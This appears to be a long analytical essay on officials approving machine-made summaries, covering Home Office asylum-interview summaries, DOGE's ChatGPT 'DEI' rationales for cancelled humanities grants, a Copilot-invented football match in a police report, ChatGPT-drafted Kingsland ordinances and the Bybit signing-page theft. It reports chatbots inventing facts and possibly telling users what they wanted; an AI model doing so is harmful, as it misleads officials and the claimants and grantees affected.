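Illingworth gives no outcome for the other 19 summaries. They may be the flagged ones, which specialists neither passed nor failed at first. This fits the numbers only loosely, because 45 failures and 19 flags make 64, but only 56 summaries went to second review. Eight might still have been waiting for second review, or the 19 might include summaries that specialists set aside for another reason.

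The 15% in the table is 30 out of 203. Open Rights Group quotes both percentages and treats each as the share of summaries unfit for use, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The better estimate depends on the purpose of the second review. If it exists to correct hasty first verdicts, 15% is the better estimate, but specialists then often disagree with one another. Assuming that all 45 failures went to second review, at most 30 of them can have failed twice, so the second reviewer overturned at least 15, or a third. If the first reviewer wrongly passed a summary, the mistake would go unnoticed, since the summary would have no reason to reach a second reviewer.

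Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. If the Home Office drew the 203 at random, the margin of error would be about five or six points either way, so chance alone would not easily explain the difference. The specialists were applying different tests, so the figures don't prove that the tool got worse. But decision-makers probably now receive many summaries that the department's own specialists would reject, which did not happen in the pilot.

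Open Rights Group emphasises how few summaries were checked, which it puts at 0.3% of all those generated between April and July. That is 203 checks divided by about 70,000 summaries, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and if the monthly figure counts cases in hand, the same case could be counted in several months, so the true share may be higher. A random sample of 203 would estimate the failure rate about equally well for 7,000 summaries or 70,000, but the low share matters because the checks find only the faults in the sample. If the 22% rate held across 70,000 summaries, around 15,000 would be faulty and the checks would have caught 45.

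### Can a summary fail for leaving something out?

The specialists' marking form has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. In September the Home Office explained that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth concludes that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

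He is right about the score. As the Home Office worded the rule, a summary does not fail just because it gets the lowest mark for relevance. An omission could still cause a failure, because a specialist who notices that the central event is missing may well decide that the summary is useless for orientation, but that depends on the specialist's judgement. If a claimant described her family, her work, six weeks in a police cell and her journey to Britain, a summary that left out the police cell would be consistent with the transcript, and a specialist could reasonably find it useful for orientation.

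Open Rights Group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear, so its wording may not capture everything specialists do. But if they follow it, the live test is more lenient on omissions than the 2024 pilot, in which missing information was an explicit reason for withdrawing a summary. Omissions are also the fault that decision-makers are least likely to report, because they would have to open the transcript to notice them. The Home Office's inbox for their complaints received seven reports in four months. Illingworth attributes the low number to under-reporting, which happens with every voluntary channel.

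The department could easily resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing the relevance scores of the 139 summaries that passed, since its specialists already score relevance.

### Do decision-makers still read the transcript?

Ministers respond to concerns about accuracy by saying that a human makes the decision. In April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must first read all the evidence and case notes. When an MP asked about error rates that month, he pointed to the pilot's methods. Both answers appear in *Asylum* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers.

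If caseworkers read every transcript in full, a bad summary does limited damage. But the department also promotes the tool for saving 23 minutes of transcript review. Illingworth argues that it saves this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, which is a little too strong. The evaluation describes the summary as a refresher, and someone who read the transcript last week might need only a page to pick up the case again. A reader who already knows the outline can also get through 50 pages faster without skipping any.

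The interviews still lend some support to Illingworth's view. Some users told the Home Office that they saved very little time because the summary had no references to the transcript. Presumably they were the ones who went back to check particular points. If checking used up most of the saving, those who saved the most time were likely the ones who checked least. The missing references also undercut the Home Office's latest description of the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told WIRED in October that the tools help staff in "navigating interview records", but a summary without page numbers gives staff little help in finding a passage in a 50-page document.

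A duty to read the transcript also does not require an official to compare the summary with it, so an official could read both and never notice that they disagree on a date. The routine quality checks would not necessarily catch this. They cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents the claimant submitted, and Illingworth reports that they leave out the summary itself. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) recommended that any future version of the tools come with comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

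Working conditions make shortcuts more likely. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that asylum casework managers focused on productivity, training was compressed and quality assurance was limited. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, after typically staying about 11 months. In terms of the earlier calculation, opening the record is a burden for these approvers. They are also less likely than experienced colleagues to notice that something is missing from an account.

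There is also little sign that the time saved has sped up the system. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all explain these changes, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed decisions. The 23-minute estimate still rests on a small pilot with self-reported times.

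Caseworkers now have both AI tools, so the same model may condense the claimant's story and the country policy against which the decision-maker judges it. Because the policy notes are themselves summaries, Open Rights Group calls the search tool's output "summaries of summaries". A decision could go wrong if, for example, one text omits that the claimant belongs to a small religious group and the other omits that the group is persecuted. Neither pilot could have detected this kind of error, because they tested the tools in different units.

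### What claimants can see and correct

Claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary that the decision-maker reads, and the Home Office does not tell them that it exists. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris in the summer, confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell asylum seekers when it has used AI in considering their claims. In an earlier answer, available on Parallel Parliament, a minister explained that claimants have never received details of the department's processes or tools, and that AI did not change this.

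That would be a reasonable answer for a new filing system, but the summary is a second account of what the claimant said, and she is allowed to correct only the first. She is also the person most likely to spot an omission, because she knows what happened to her and what she told the interviewer, whereas a specialist has to compare 50 pages with one.

Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, paid for a legal opinion on the tools and published it in March 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the opinion, and they think the Home Office may be breaching its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also assesses the tools against the UK government's AI Playbook, official guidance whose principles include knowing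 the limits of AI and having the right assurance in place. The barristers concluded that the failure to follow the Playbook and to meet domestic and international obligations is likely to be unlawful. The opinion is not binding, but it may help claimants who want to challenge a decision in court.

The ministers' argument helps them most on fairness. If the decision-maker read the whole transcript and relied on it, the Home Office can argue that an inaccurate summary made no difference to the result. A claimant would then have to show that it did, which is hard without seeing the summary.

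Data protection law is a harder problem for the Home Office. People in the UK have a right to have their inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not an official relied on it. According to the opinion, there may be a breach if claimants have no chance to correct a wrong summary. Claimants who don't know that the summary exists can hardly ask for a correction.

The Home Office says its equality assessments show that it complies with its legal duty to consider the effects on different groups, but it has not published them. The pilot compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, though the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. A pilot this small can't show how the summaries affect groups with few claimants, whose circumstances a general-purpose model may handle worst.

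The Home Office could let claimants check the summary along with the interview record. Officials would have to verify corrections against the transcript, which would use up some of the 23 minutes, and some claimants would try to add points they had not made in the interview. But the correction procedure for the interview record already exists, so the department would be extending it by a page or two.

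The next outside scrutiny may come from the Chief Inspector. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported on 27 October that the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, though the inspectorate would not confirm what it was considering. The Home Office plans no independent audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage, but it has committed to publishing updated evaluations. A useful evaluation would test the situation that the pilot screened out, by giving decision-makers closed cases with summaries that omit a decisive fact and counting how many of them find it in the transcript. Using closed cases would put no claimant at risk, and the result would show how far the requirement to read all the evidence protects people in practice.

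## ChatGPT rationales and the cancelled humanities grants in the United States

The Home Office keeps the prompts of its asylum tool secret, but a lawsuit in the United States made public the exact question that government staff put to a chatbot before they acted on its answers. The staff, from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump created in January 2025, were looking for grants to end at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that has funded scholars, museums and archives since 1965. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees, whose grants were together worth over $100 million, received termination notices bearing the name of the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald.

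The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the file was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) used these documents and depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) to reconstruct what had happened.

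### From the grant file to a spreadsheet cell

A grant from the endowment normally leaves an extensive source record. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. The endowment very rarely ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, and in those the grantee had broken the terms.

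In January 2025, executive orders told agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. The endowment's staff rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 was connected to these subjects, as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. The two men received the staff's spreadsheet of ratings the next day. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

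Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated not applicable. He testified that he wanted to isolate more grants to terminate. He put each grant's short description from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT. ACLS's list of exhibits gives the number of descriptions as 1,162. Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications or the reviewers' reports, and Cavanaugh considered the descriptions thorough enough.

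The model therefore received only a paragraph about each project instead of the full application. If that paragraph left out the application's explanation of the project's method or scholarly value, a better model could not have recovered it.

### What the question asked for

Each request to ChatGPT began with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* gives a longer version that also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Some answers in the court record contain those phrases, so either Fox did not use the longer version every time or ChatGPT did not follow it. Techdirt also reports that nobody had told Fox to use a chatbot.

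The words "at all" set the threshold so low that a passing mention of a minority counted as much as a campaign for quotas. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The limit of 120 characters, about 20 words, left room for one reason and hardly any for a qualification. The verdict came before the explanation, and because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, the explanation had to fit the verdict already given.

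Nothing in the prompt concerned the project's quality or whether the grantee had kept to the grant's terms. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so in effect he asked for only one side of the argument.

### Two descriptions and the reasons they produced

One grant supported a history called "How the City Became Plastic". According to its description, people from the plastics industry persuaded or forced city officials between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite building codes and waste programmes in the industry's favour. The project drew on evidence from cities including New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. ChatGPT answered "Yes", followed by a sentence about the industry's influence on city officials and its effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and then "#DEI".

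The middle sentence fairly summarizes the description, but it contains nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion, so it doesn't support the verdict stated before and after it. The answer is also nearly 180 characters long, well over the limit. An attentive reader could see that something had gone wrong.

The other grant concerned flap books, which have paper parts that a reader lifts to see what is underneath. According to its description, a pilot project would digitise some from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota so that users could still interact with them on a screen. ChatGPT linked this to DEI on the grounds that the project addressed a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald this reason in his deposition, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant.

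This is a worse fault for an approver because the reason reads well. The part of the description that McMahon quotes is about a technical problem and does not mention inclusivity, but someone who saw only the reason would have no cause to doubt it.

### The answers that Fox thought were right

ChatGPT made mistakes about both of those grants, but a more accurate model would not have saved many others, because ChatGPT gave Fox the answers he wanted. One grant supported a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. ChatGPT linked it to DEI because it dealt with gender-based violence and marginalised voices, and Fox testified that the film was "inherently related to DEI". He also agreed with ChatGPT's answer on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, because the film focused on "a singular race".

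Fox's question had therefore shaped the summary before the model could make any error. In the endowment's founding law, Congress told it to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that "have traditionally been underrepresented". ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California because it preserved and shared "underrepresented voices". That is a reason to fund the project under the law, but it appeared in a column headed "DEI Rationale" as the reason to cancel the grant. If Fox had asked whether each project served the law's purposes and whether the grantee had met the terms, the same descriptions would have produced a very different spreadsheet.

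McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the user was looking for reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. Chatbots do tend to agree with their users, but ChatGPT did not answer "Yes" to everything. It answered "No" for a project that offered war literature to veterans, serving soldiers and the public in West Texas, because the project "focuses on veterans", but "Yes" for a series of discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans.

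Those answers differ because of the question, and the words "at all" could explain many of the stranger ones. Running the 1,162 descriptions again with a neutral question would help show how much the wording contributed. The two veterans' projects would clearly have looked alike to an official who had asked whether the money was well spent.

### What the acting chairman saw and signed

Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into his spreadsheets and combined them with the staff's ratings to make lists with a yes-or-no column for DEI and a column of rationales. He presented the lists to McDonald without telling him where the rationales came from. McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

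McDonald had little time to examine the lists of grants to cancel. They contained about 1,477 entries, which would have taken him nearly 25 hours to read at one minute each. On 31 March Fox wrote to him that "we're getting pressure from the top on this", and on 2 April Fox carried out most of the terminations. Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

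McDonald still objected. In an email on 1 April, he argued that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the rationale itself made clear that a project had no DEI component. An approver who applies this test can catch only rationales whose flaws show in the text. McDonald could have caught the plastics grant this way, but he would have missed the flap books unless he already knew the project.

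Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's recommendation, as he had half expected. "It's your decision," he had written in the same email. The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* quotes his explanation that the President had instructed the endowment to cooperate with DOGE. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

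DOGE staff drafted the notices and sent them from addresses outside the endowment. McDonald let them use his name, and testified that they presumably typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. The version McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but does not mention DEI or the grantee's project, so a grantee could not have learned from it what ChatGPT had written, or contested it. The signature still misleads people. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants on information from subordinates, which is how the notices were made to look.

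The case is therefore poor evidence that a slanted summary can persuade an approver. McDonald saw through some of the rationales, but this made no difference because he had lost the power to refuse.

The rationales also determined fewer cancellations than some accounts suggest. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) treats ChatGPT's answers as the basis for all of the more than 1,400 terminations. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because the process had linked them to DEI, and the staff's own ratings probably account for some of those. The other 420 or so were on the lists because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from that period survived, so DOGE cancelled about nine in ten of the roughly 460 grants without the DEI label. If DOGE would have cancelled the same share of the 1,057 without the label, the label changed the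 outcome for only about 90 of them and gave the rest a reason that looked specific to each project.

### "Only context"

In court, the government argued that ChatGPT had made any classification by viewpoint, and that Fox had used the tool only to highlight the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this defence. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion (whether a grant related at all to DEI) and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the chatbot. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are its own "for constitutional purposes".

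Under this reasoning, officials are responsible for the question because of the prompt they gave ChatGPT, and for the answers because of what they did with them. An official who asked the same question, checked every answer against the application and discarded the bad ones could reject the charge of rubber-stamping, but she would still have to defend the criterion in the prompt.

Ascher points out that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually plain evidence of motive. Officials seldom write down that they are looking for projects about a particular race, but Fox's spreadsheet recorded the question next to hundreds of answers. Future cases may lack such evidence, because an agency that had learned from this one could ask whether each grant "fits current priorities" and put the list of priorities in instructions that nobody outside the agency sees. That question would look harmless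 but could produce the same answers.

Ascher proposes that agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. Here, someone could have compared every one-line reason with the paragraph it came from in a few days, which would have exposed the flap-book error. But if Fox had done the checking, the Holocaust documentary would still have lost its grant, because he defended that answer in his deposition. A reviewer who also wrote the question catches the model's mistakes but does not reconsider the question.

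### The judgment

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end the endowment's grants. The finding about DOGE's authority depended on who had actually made the decision. It would have been much weaker if McDonald had read the same spreadsheet and freely agreed with it. The other two findings would have remained, because they concern the criterion for ending the grants. McMahon did not have to decide what an approver is entitled to know about the author of the reasons he is given.

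ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) quotes the judge's declaration that the grant terminations were "without legal effect". She ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). Grantees who want an order for payment may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government.

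McMahon did not decide whether the Authors Guild and the individual grantees could also rely on the general law on how agencies make decisions, and they reserved the right to appeal on that point. Ascher, writing eight weeks after the judgment, mentions no appeal by the government, which normally has 60 days to file one. The ruling does not bind other federal judges, because it comes from a district court.

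## The Birmingham football decision: one police report for a whole panel

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied on West Midlands Police for its account of the risk, although a panel ought to be harder to steer than the humanities endowment's single acting chairman, whom two DOGE employees could overrule. A police report to the panel mentioned an earlier match in England that never took place, and the chief constable eventually admitted that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

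The panel had decided on the ban a week before it received the report with the invented match, so these facts don't show that a chatbot caused the ban. Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reported that an "AI hallucination" had helped police justify the move, which fits the justification the force wrote afterwards.

### Who sat on the panel and what they received

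The police force asked for a match with no away fans, and its officers also wrote the account the panel would use to judge that request. The underlying sources included official Dutch reports, intelligence logs and a video call with Dutch police.

Safety advisory groups bring together councils, event organisers and other bodies, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Birmingham City Council convened and chaired the Birmingham group, which included councillors, and had the final say through the stadium's safety certificate. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, reports that one councillor had promoted a petition to cancel the match and another told the panel that his community did not want it to go ahead. The MPs could neither conclude that politics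 had influenced the decision nor rule it out.

The most detailed account of the information the panel used comes from Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces in England and Wales. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on 20 interviews, about 200 documents and recordings of the meetings.

| Date, October 2025 | What the police provided | What Cooke found |
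|---|---|---|
| 7th | Oral briefing to the panel | Accurate in substance, apart from one officer's figure for burned flags |
| 10th | Letter to the panel's chair | Inaccurate statements and a one-sided account of the violence in Amsterdam |
| 16th | Oral briefing, after which the panel decided on the ban | Did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24th | Written report, for a fresh look at the decision | Repeated the inaccuracies and added others, including the invented match |

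The force had at first planned to admit the away fans. It changed its mind after the 1 October video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and after reading Dutch reports on the disorder there. Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away.

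Both inaccurate documents were written in response to requests for better evidence. On 9 October the chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" because some people had challenged the proposal to exclude away fans, and the letter of 10 October was the reply. After the Prime Minister and others criticised the ban, the chair asked for a written report on the intelligence behind it. The committee concluded that the panel had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to seek more afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "harden" their case. The chair got more detail each time, but only from the police, who had made the recommendation.

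### The invented match and the other claims

The invented match appears in one sentence of the 24 October report. That sentence gives Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. As Cooke quotes it, the sentence contains nothing about violence, so it did little to support a ban.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies, all about Amsterdam, which mattered far more to the argument. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The report also accused 500 to 600 Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members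 of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. The report also described serious assaults on taxi drivers, but the Dutch record contained only one report of an assault on a driver.

There was real disorder in Amsterdam, and Cooke found evidence that Maccabi fans had targeted individual Muslims and supporters of the Palestinians. But all seven errors made the disorder look worse or the fans' part in it larger. Cooke attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes.

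The panel also heard little about some facts that pointed the other way. The force had intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the committee found that the force's evidence to the panel concentrated on the danger from the visitors. Officers said that Jewish groups were among those with concerns about the fixture. However, the force's own files recorded a warning from a regional representative of the Community Security Trust, a charity that works for the safety of British Jews, that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban.

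### How much Copilot contributed

The invented match can't have swayed the panel on 16 October, because the police did not mention it there. It might have influenced the officers who made the recommendation, if they had already run the search by then. It was in front of the panel on 24 October, when the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", but it was a minor sentence in a long argument for a decision the panel had already made.

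The stronger but less well-known evidence against Copilot is confidential material, seen by the committee, indicating that some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of those claims were in the letter of 10 October, six days before the decision. Cooke's letter links Copilot only to the West Ham match, and the committee does not say which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot. Without the wording of the query, it is also impossible to tell whether an officer asked a leading question, as Justin Fox did about the humanities grants.

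Even so, the force had settled on its preference before it sent that letter, since the chair was asking for reasons to support that preference. Its officers had also read Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims. Copilot seems to have supplied material for a case the police had already decided to make. Without Copilot, they would probably still have recommended the ban because of what they took from the call with the Dutch and the tension in Birmingham, although their letter to the chair might have been weaker.

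### What the panel could check

A member who doubted the West Ham match could have looked up the club's results. The violence in Amsterdam was also on the public record, including in a May 2025 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate. Having more readers helps with claims that can be checked this way. If each of a panel's ten members has a 10% chance of looking up a given claim, all ten would miss an error 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a single reader. This assumes that the members act independently, which they won't if each supposes that the police have already checked.

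The police had not checked the report properly. The officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it, and some of its contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. No member of the panel could test an account of the video call, because the notes no longer existed. So none of the ten members had any chance of finding an error, and neither did the panel as a whole. This is shared-source failure, as in the Bybit theft, though nobody in Birmingham appears to have set out to deceive the panel.

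The police also dominated the meetings. Cooke noted how many officers attended and how senior they were and concluded that the emphasis of their case left members "little or no option" but to accept it.

The council could easily have checked the report with the Dutch police in October. When The Sunday Times asked them about it in November, they did not recognise parts of it, and they later gave the inspectors and the MPs similar answers. In preparing the report, the force apparently consulted no police outside the Netherlands, although Maccabi had since played in other European countries.

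Afterwards, each side attributed the decision to the other. The day after the ban, Birmingham City Council's *Statement on Safety Advisory Group's decision* (2025) described it as based on a risk assessment from West Midlands Police. In November, the elected commissioner who oversees the force told MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that the panel was accountable for it, although the panel had deferred to the police on the facts.

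### The chief constable's own briefing

Guildford gave three explanations for the invented match. On 1 December he told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, with a note on the subject from his force, he told the MPs that West Midlands Police did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Meanwhile, someone else from the force had told Cooke's inspectors that it was a Copilot "hallucination". In a letter dated 12 January, Guildford accepted this and apologised.

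The committee concluded that the chief constable had not intentionally misled it. Some people in the force knew by 6 January that officers had used Copilot without authorisation, but nobody had told him, so he had also relied on an inaccurate briefing from his own staff. The MPs still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since they had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier.

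Cooke's findings came out on 14 January, and The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reported the home secretary's response the same day. Guildford then stepped down. In September, the police watchdog was still investigating him and three other officers and staff for possible gross misconduct.

The inspectorate's final report, also from September, recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also recommends new guidance under which members of safety panels declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. Those rules might have caught the West Ham match. But a declaration is of limited use when the officers who used the tool do not tell their own chief, and checks on AI output would not have caught the exaggerations that officers introduced themselves. The committee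 came closer to addressing the cause when it asked the government to consider how much challenge such panels should have the resources to provide.

### Ordinances from ChatGPT in Kingsland, Georgia

The council in Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, had the full text of what it was approving but did not know who had written it. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by the journalist Steven Hsieh, draws on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that the city manager, Lee Spell, released after a public records request. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT rules that another Georgia county had proposed for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland, which took less than a minute. In March the council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member said they didn't know who had put it together but that it was "really good work". According to AI Governance Institute's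 *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the text.

The ordinance allowed large data centres in a Heavy Industrial district that the city's code does not have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. All three members who voted had the same text and missed the error. The council rescinded the ordinance two months later because the city had held no public hearing, not because of the error.

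Spell replied to Hsieh that "every single ordinance does get human review" and that ChatGPT was not running the city. The city's water superintendent had read another of the ChatGPT ordinances, on preventing backflow into the water supply, before it went to the council, which approved the package almost word for word. When Hsieh later asked him about the ordinance, he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he called the annual $25 charge for registering each device a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it only once.

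## The Bybit theft: several signers, one false display

At Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, thieves deliberately deceived the approvers, which nobody appears to have done in Birmingham or Kingsland. On 21 February 2025, three Bybit executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. Half an hour after the last of them signed, the chief financial officer phoned him to say that the money was gone. The thieves had taken about $1.5 billion. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

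The thieves did not forge any signatures. They obtained three genuine ones for a transaction that the signers had never seen described.

### Three signatures out of six

Bybit kept the money on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Small programs on Ethereum, called smart contracts, can hold funds and release them under fixed rules. Bybit's wallet was a smart contract built on free software from the provider Safe. It was a cold wallet, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as long-term offline storage. From time to time Bybit moved some of the balance to a wallet connected to the internet, from which it could pay customers.

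Six people could approve such a transfer, and the wallet needed any three of them. Each signer holds a private key, a secret number, on a device separate from her computer. A thief who steals two keys cannot move the money, and the company can lose three and still reach it. To sign a transaction, the device combines the key with the transaction's exact content to produce a signature. Anyone can check that the signature matches both, and changing one character of the transaction makes the signature invalid.

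The wallet received three valid signatures and carried out the transaction they covered, as it was designed to do. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that nobody broke the cryptography.

### What the signers saw and what they signed

The source record was the transaction, a string of code that few people can read. Safe's web page acted as the summariser, turning the code into a readable request. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to sign, from his home in Singapore. According to Cyfrin Updraft's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*, a lesson in an online course on wallet security, he checked that he was on Safe's real website and that the destination was correct, and the page passed both checks. Zhou said all the signers saw the same false screen, according to the security firm CertiK. Bybit's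 first public post, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), described an attack that displayed the correct address while altering the underlying logic.

| | On the signers' computers | In the transaction they signed | On a separate signing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency | A command that replaced the program controlling the wallet | The type of command, if the device could decode it; otherwise a string of code |
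| Destination | Bybit's correct address | A contract belonging to the attackers | The unfamiliar address, if the device displayed it |
| Consequence | Ether moves to another Bybit wallet | The attackers control the whole balance | Left for the signer to work out |

The transaction the executives signed moved no ether. It replaced the wallet's program, and the attackers then emptied the wallet with their own commands, which nobody at Bybit had to approve. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token.

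The right-hand column is the least certain, because the published accounts do not establish what the executives' devices displayed. Zhou admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his device. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes an analyst who said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Cyfrin Updraft treats this failure to verify as the decisive mistake, and argues that a careful reader might have noticed an unfamiliar address or an unusual type of command.

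That criticism is fair only if the devices displayed something a person could interpret. When a device cannot decode a transaction, it shows raw code or a short fingerprint of it, and the signer approves without knowing what it means, a practice called blind signing. Zhou had also checked roughly what most people check, and the attackers' page showed the correct address. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users, most of them experienced, and found that 78% looked at the amount and 71% at the recipient's address, while few examined anything more technical.

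Afterwards each company defended its own part of the system. In a press release on 27 February, Bybit said that two forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its infrastructure. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that one of them, Sygnia, traced the attack to Safe's side, and that Safe confirmed the findings. Safe's own preliminary investigation found that its user interface had been compromised but its wallet contract had not, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*. The two companies' statements are compatible because the fault lay in the page between Bybit's executives and the wallet. Other firms blamed Bybit for its choice of supplier. An executive at Ledger, which made Zhou's signing device and sells a storage system for companies, argued that Safe's tool was better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges, in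 a New York Times report reprinted as the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

### Why more signers would not have helped

This was shared-source failure, because Bybit's signers kept their keys apart but read the same page. Once the attackers controlled that page, they could mislead six signers as easily as one, so if Bybit had required all six signatures, all six signers would have seen the same false display. Zhou may have been reassured by the two colleagues who had already approved, but they had relied on the same page, so their signatures gave him no further evidence that it was true.

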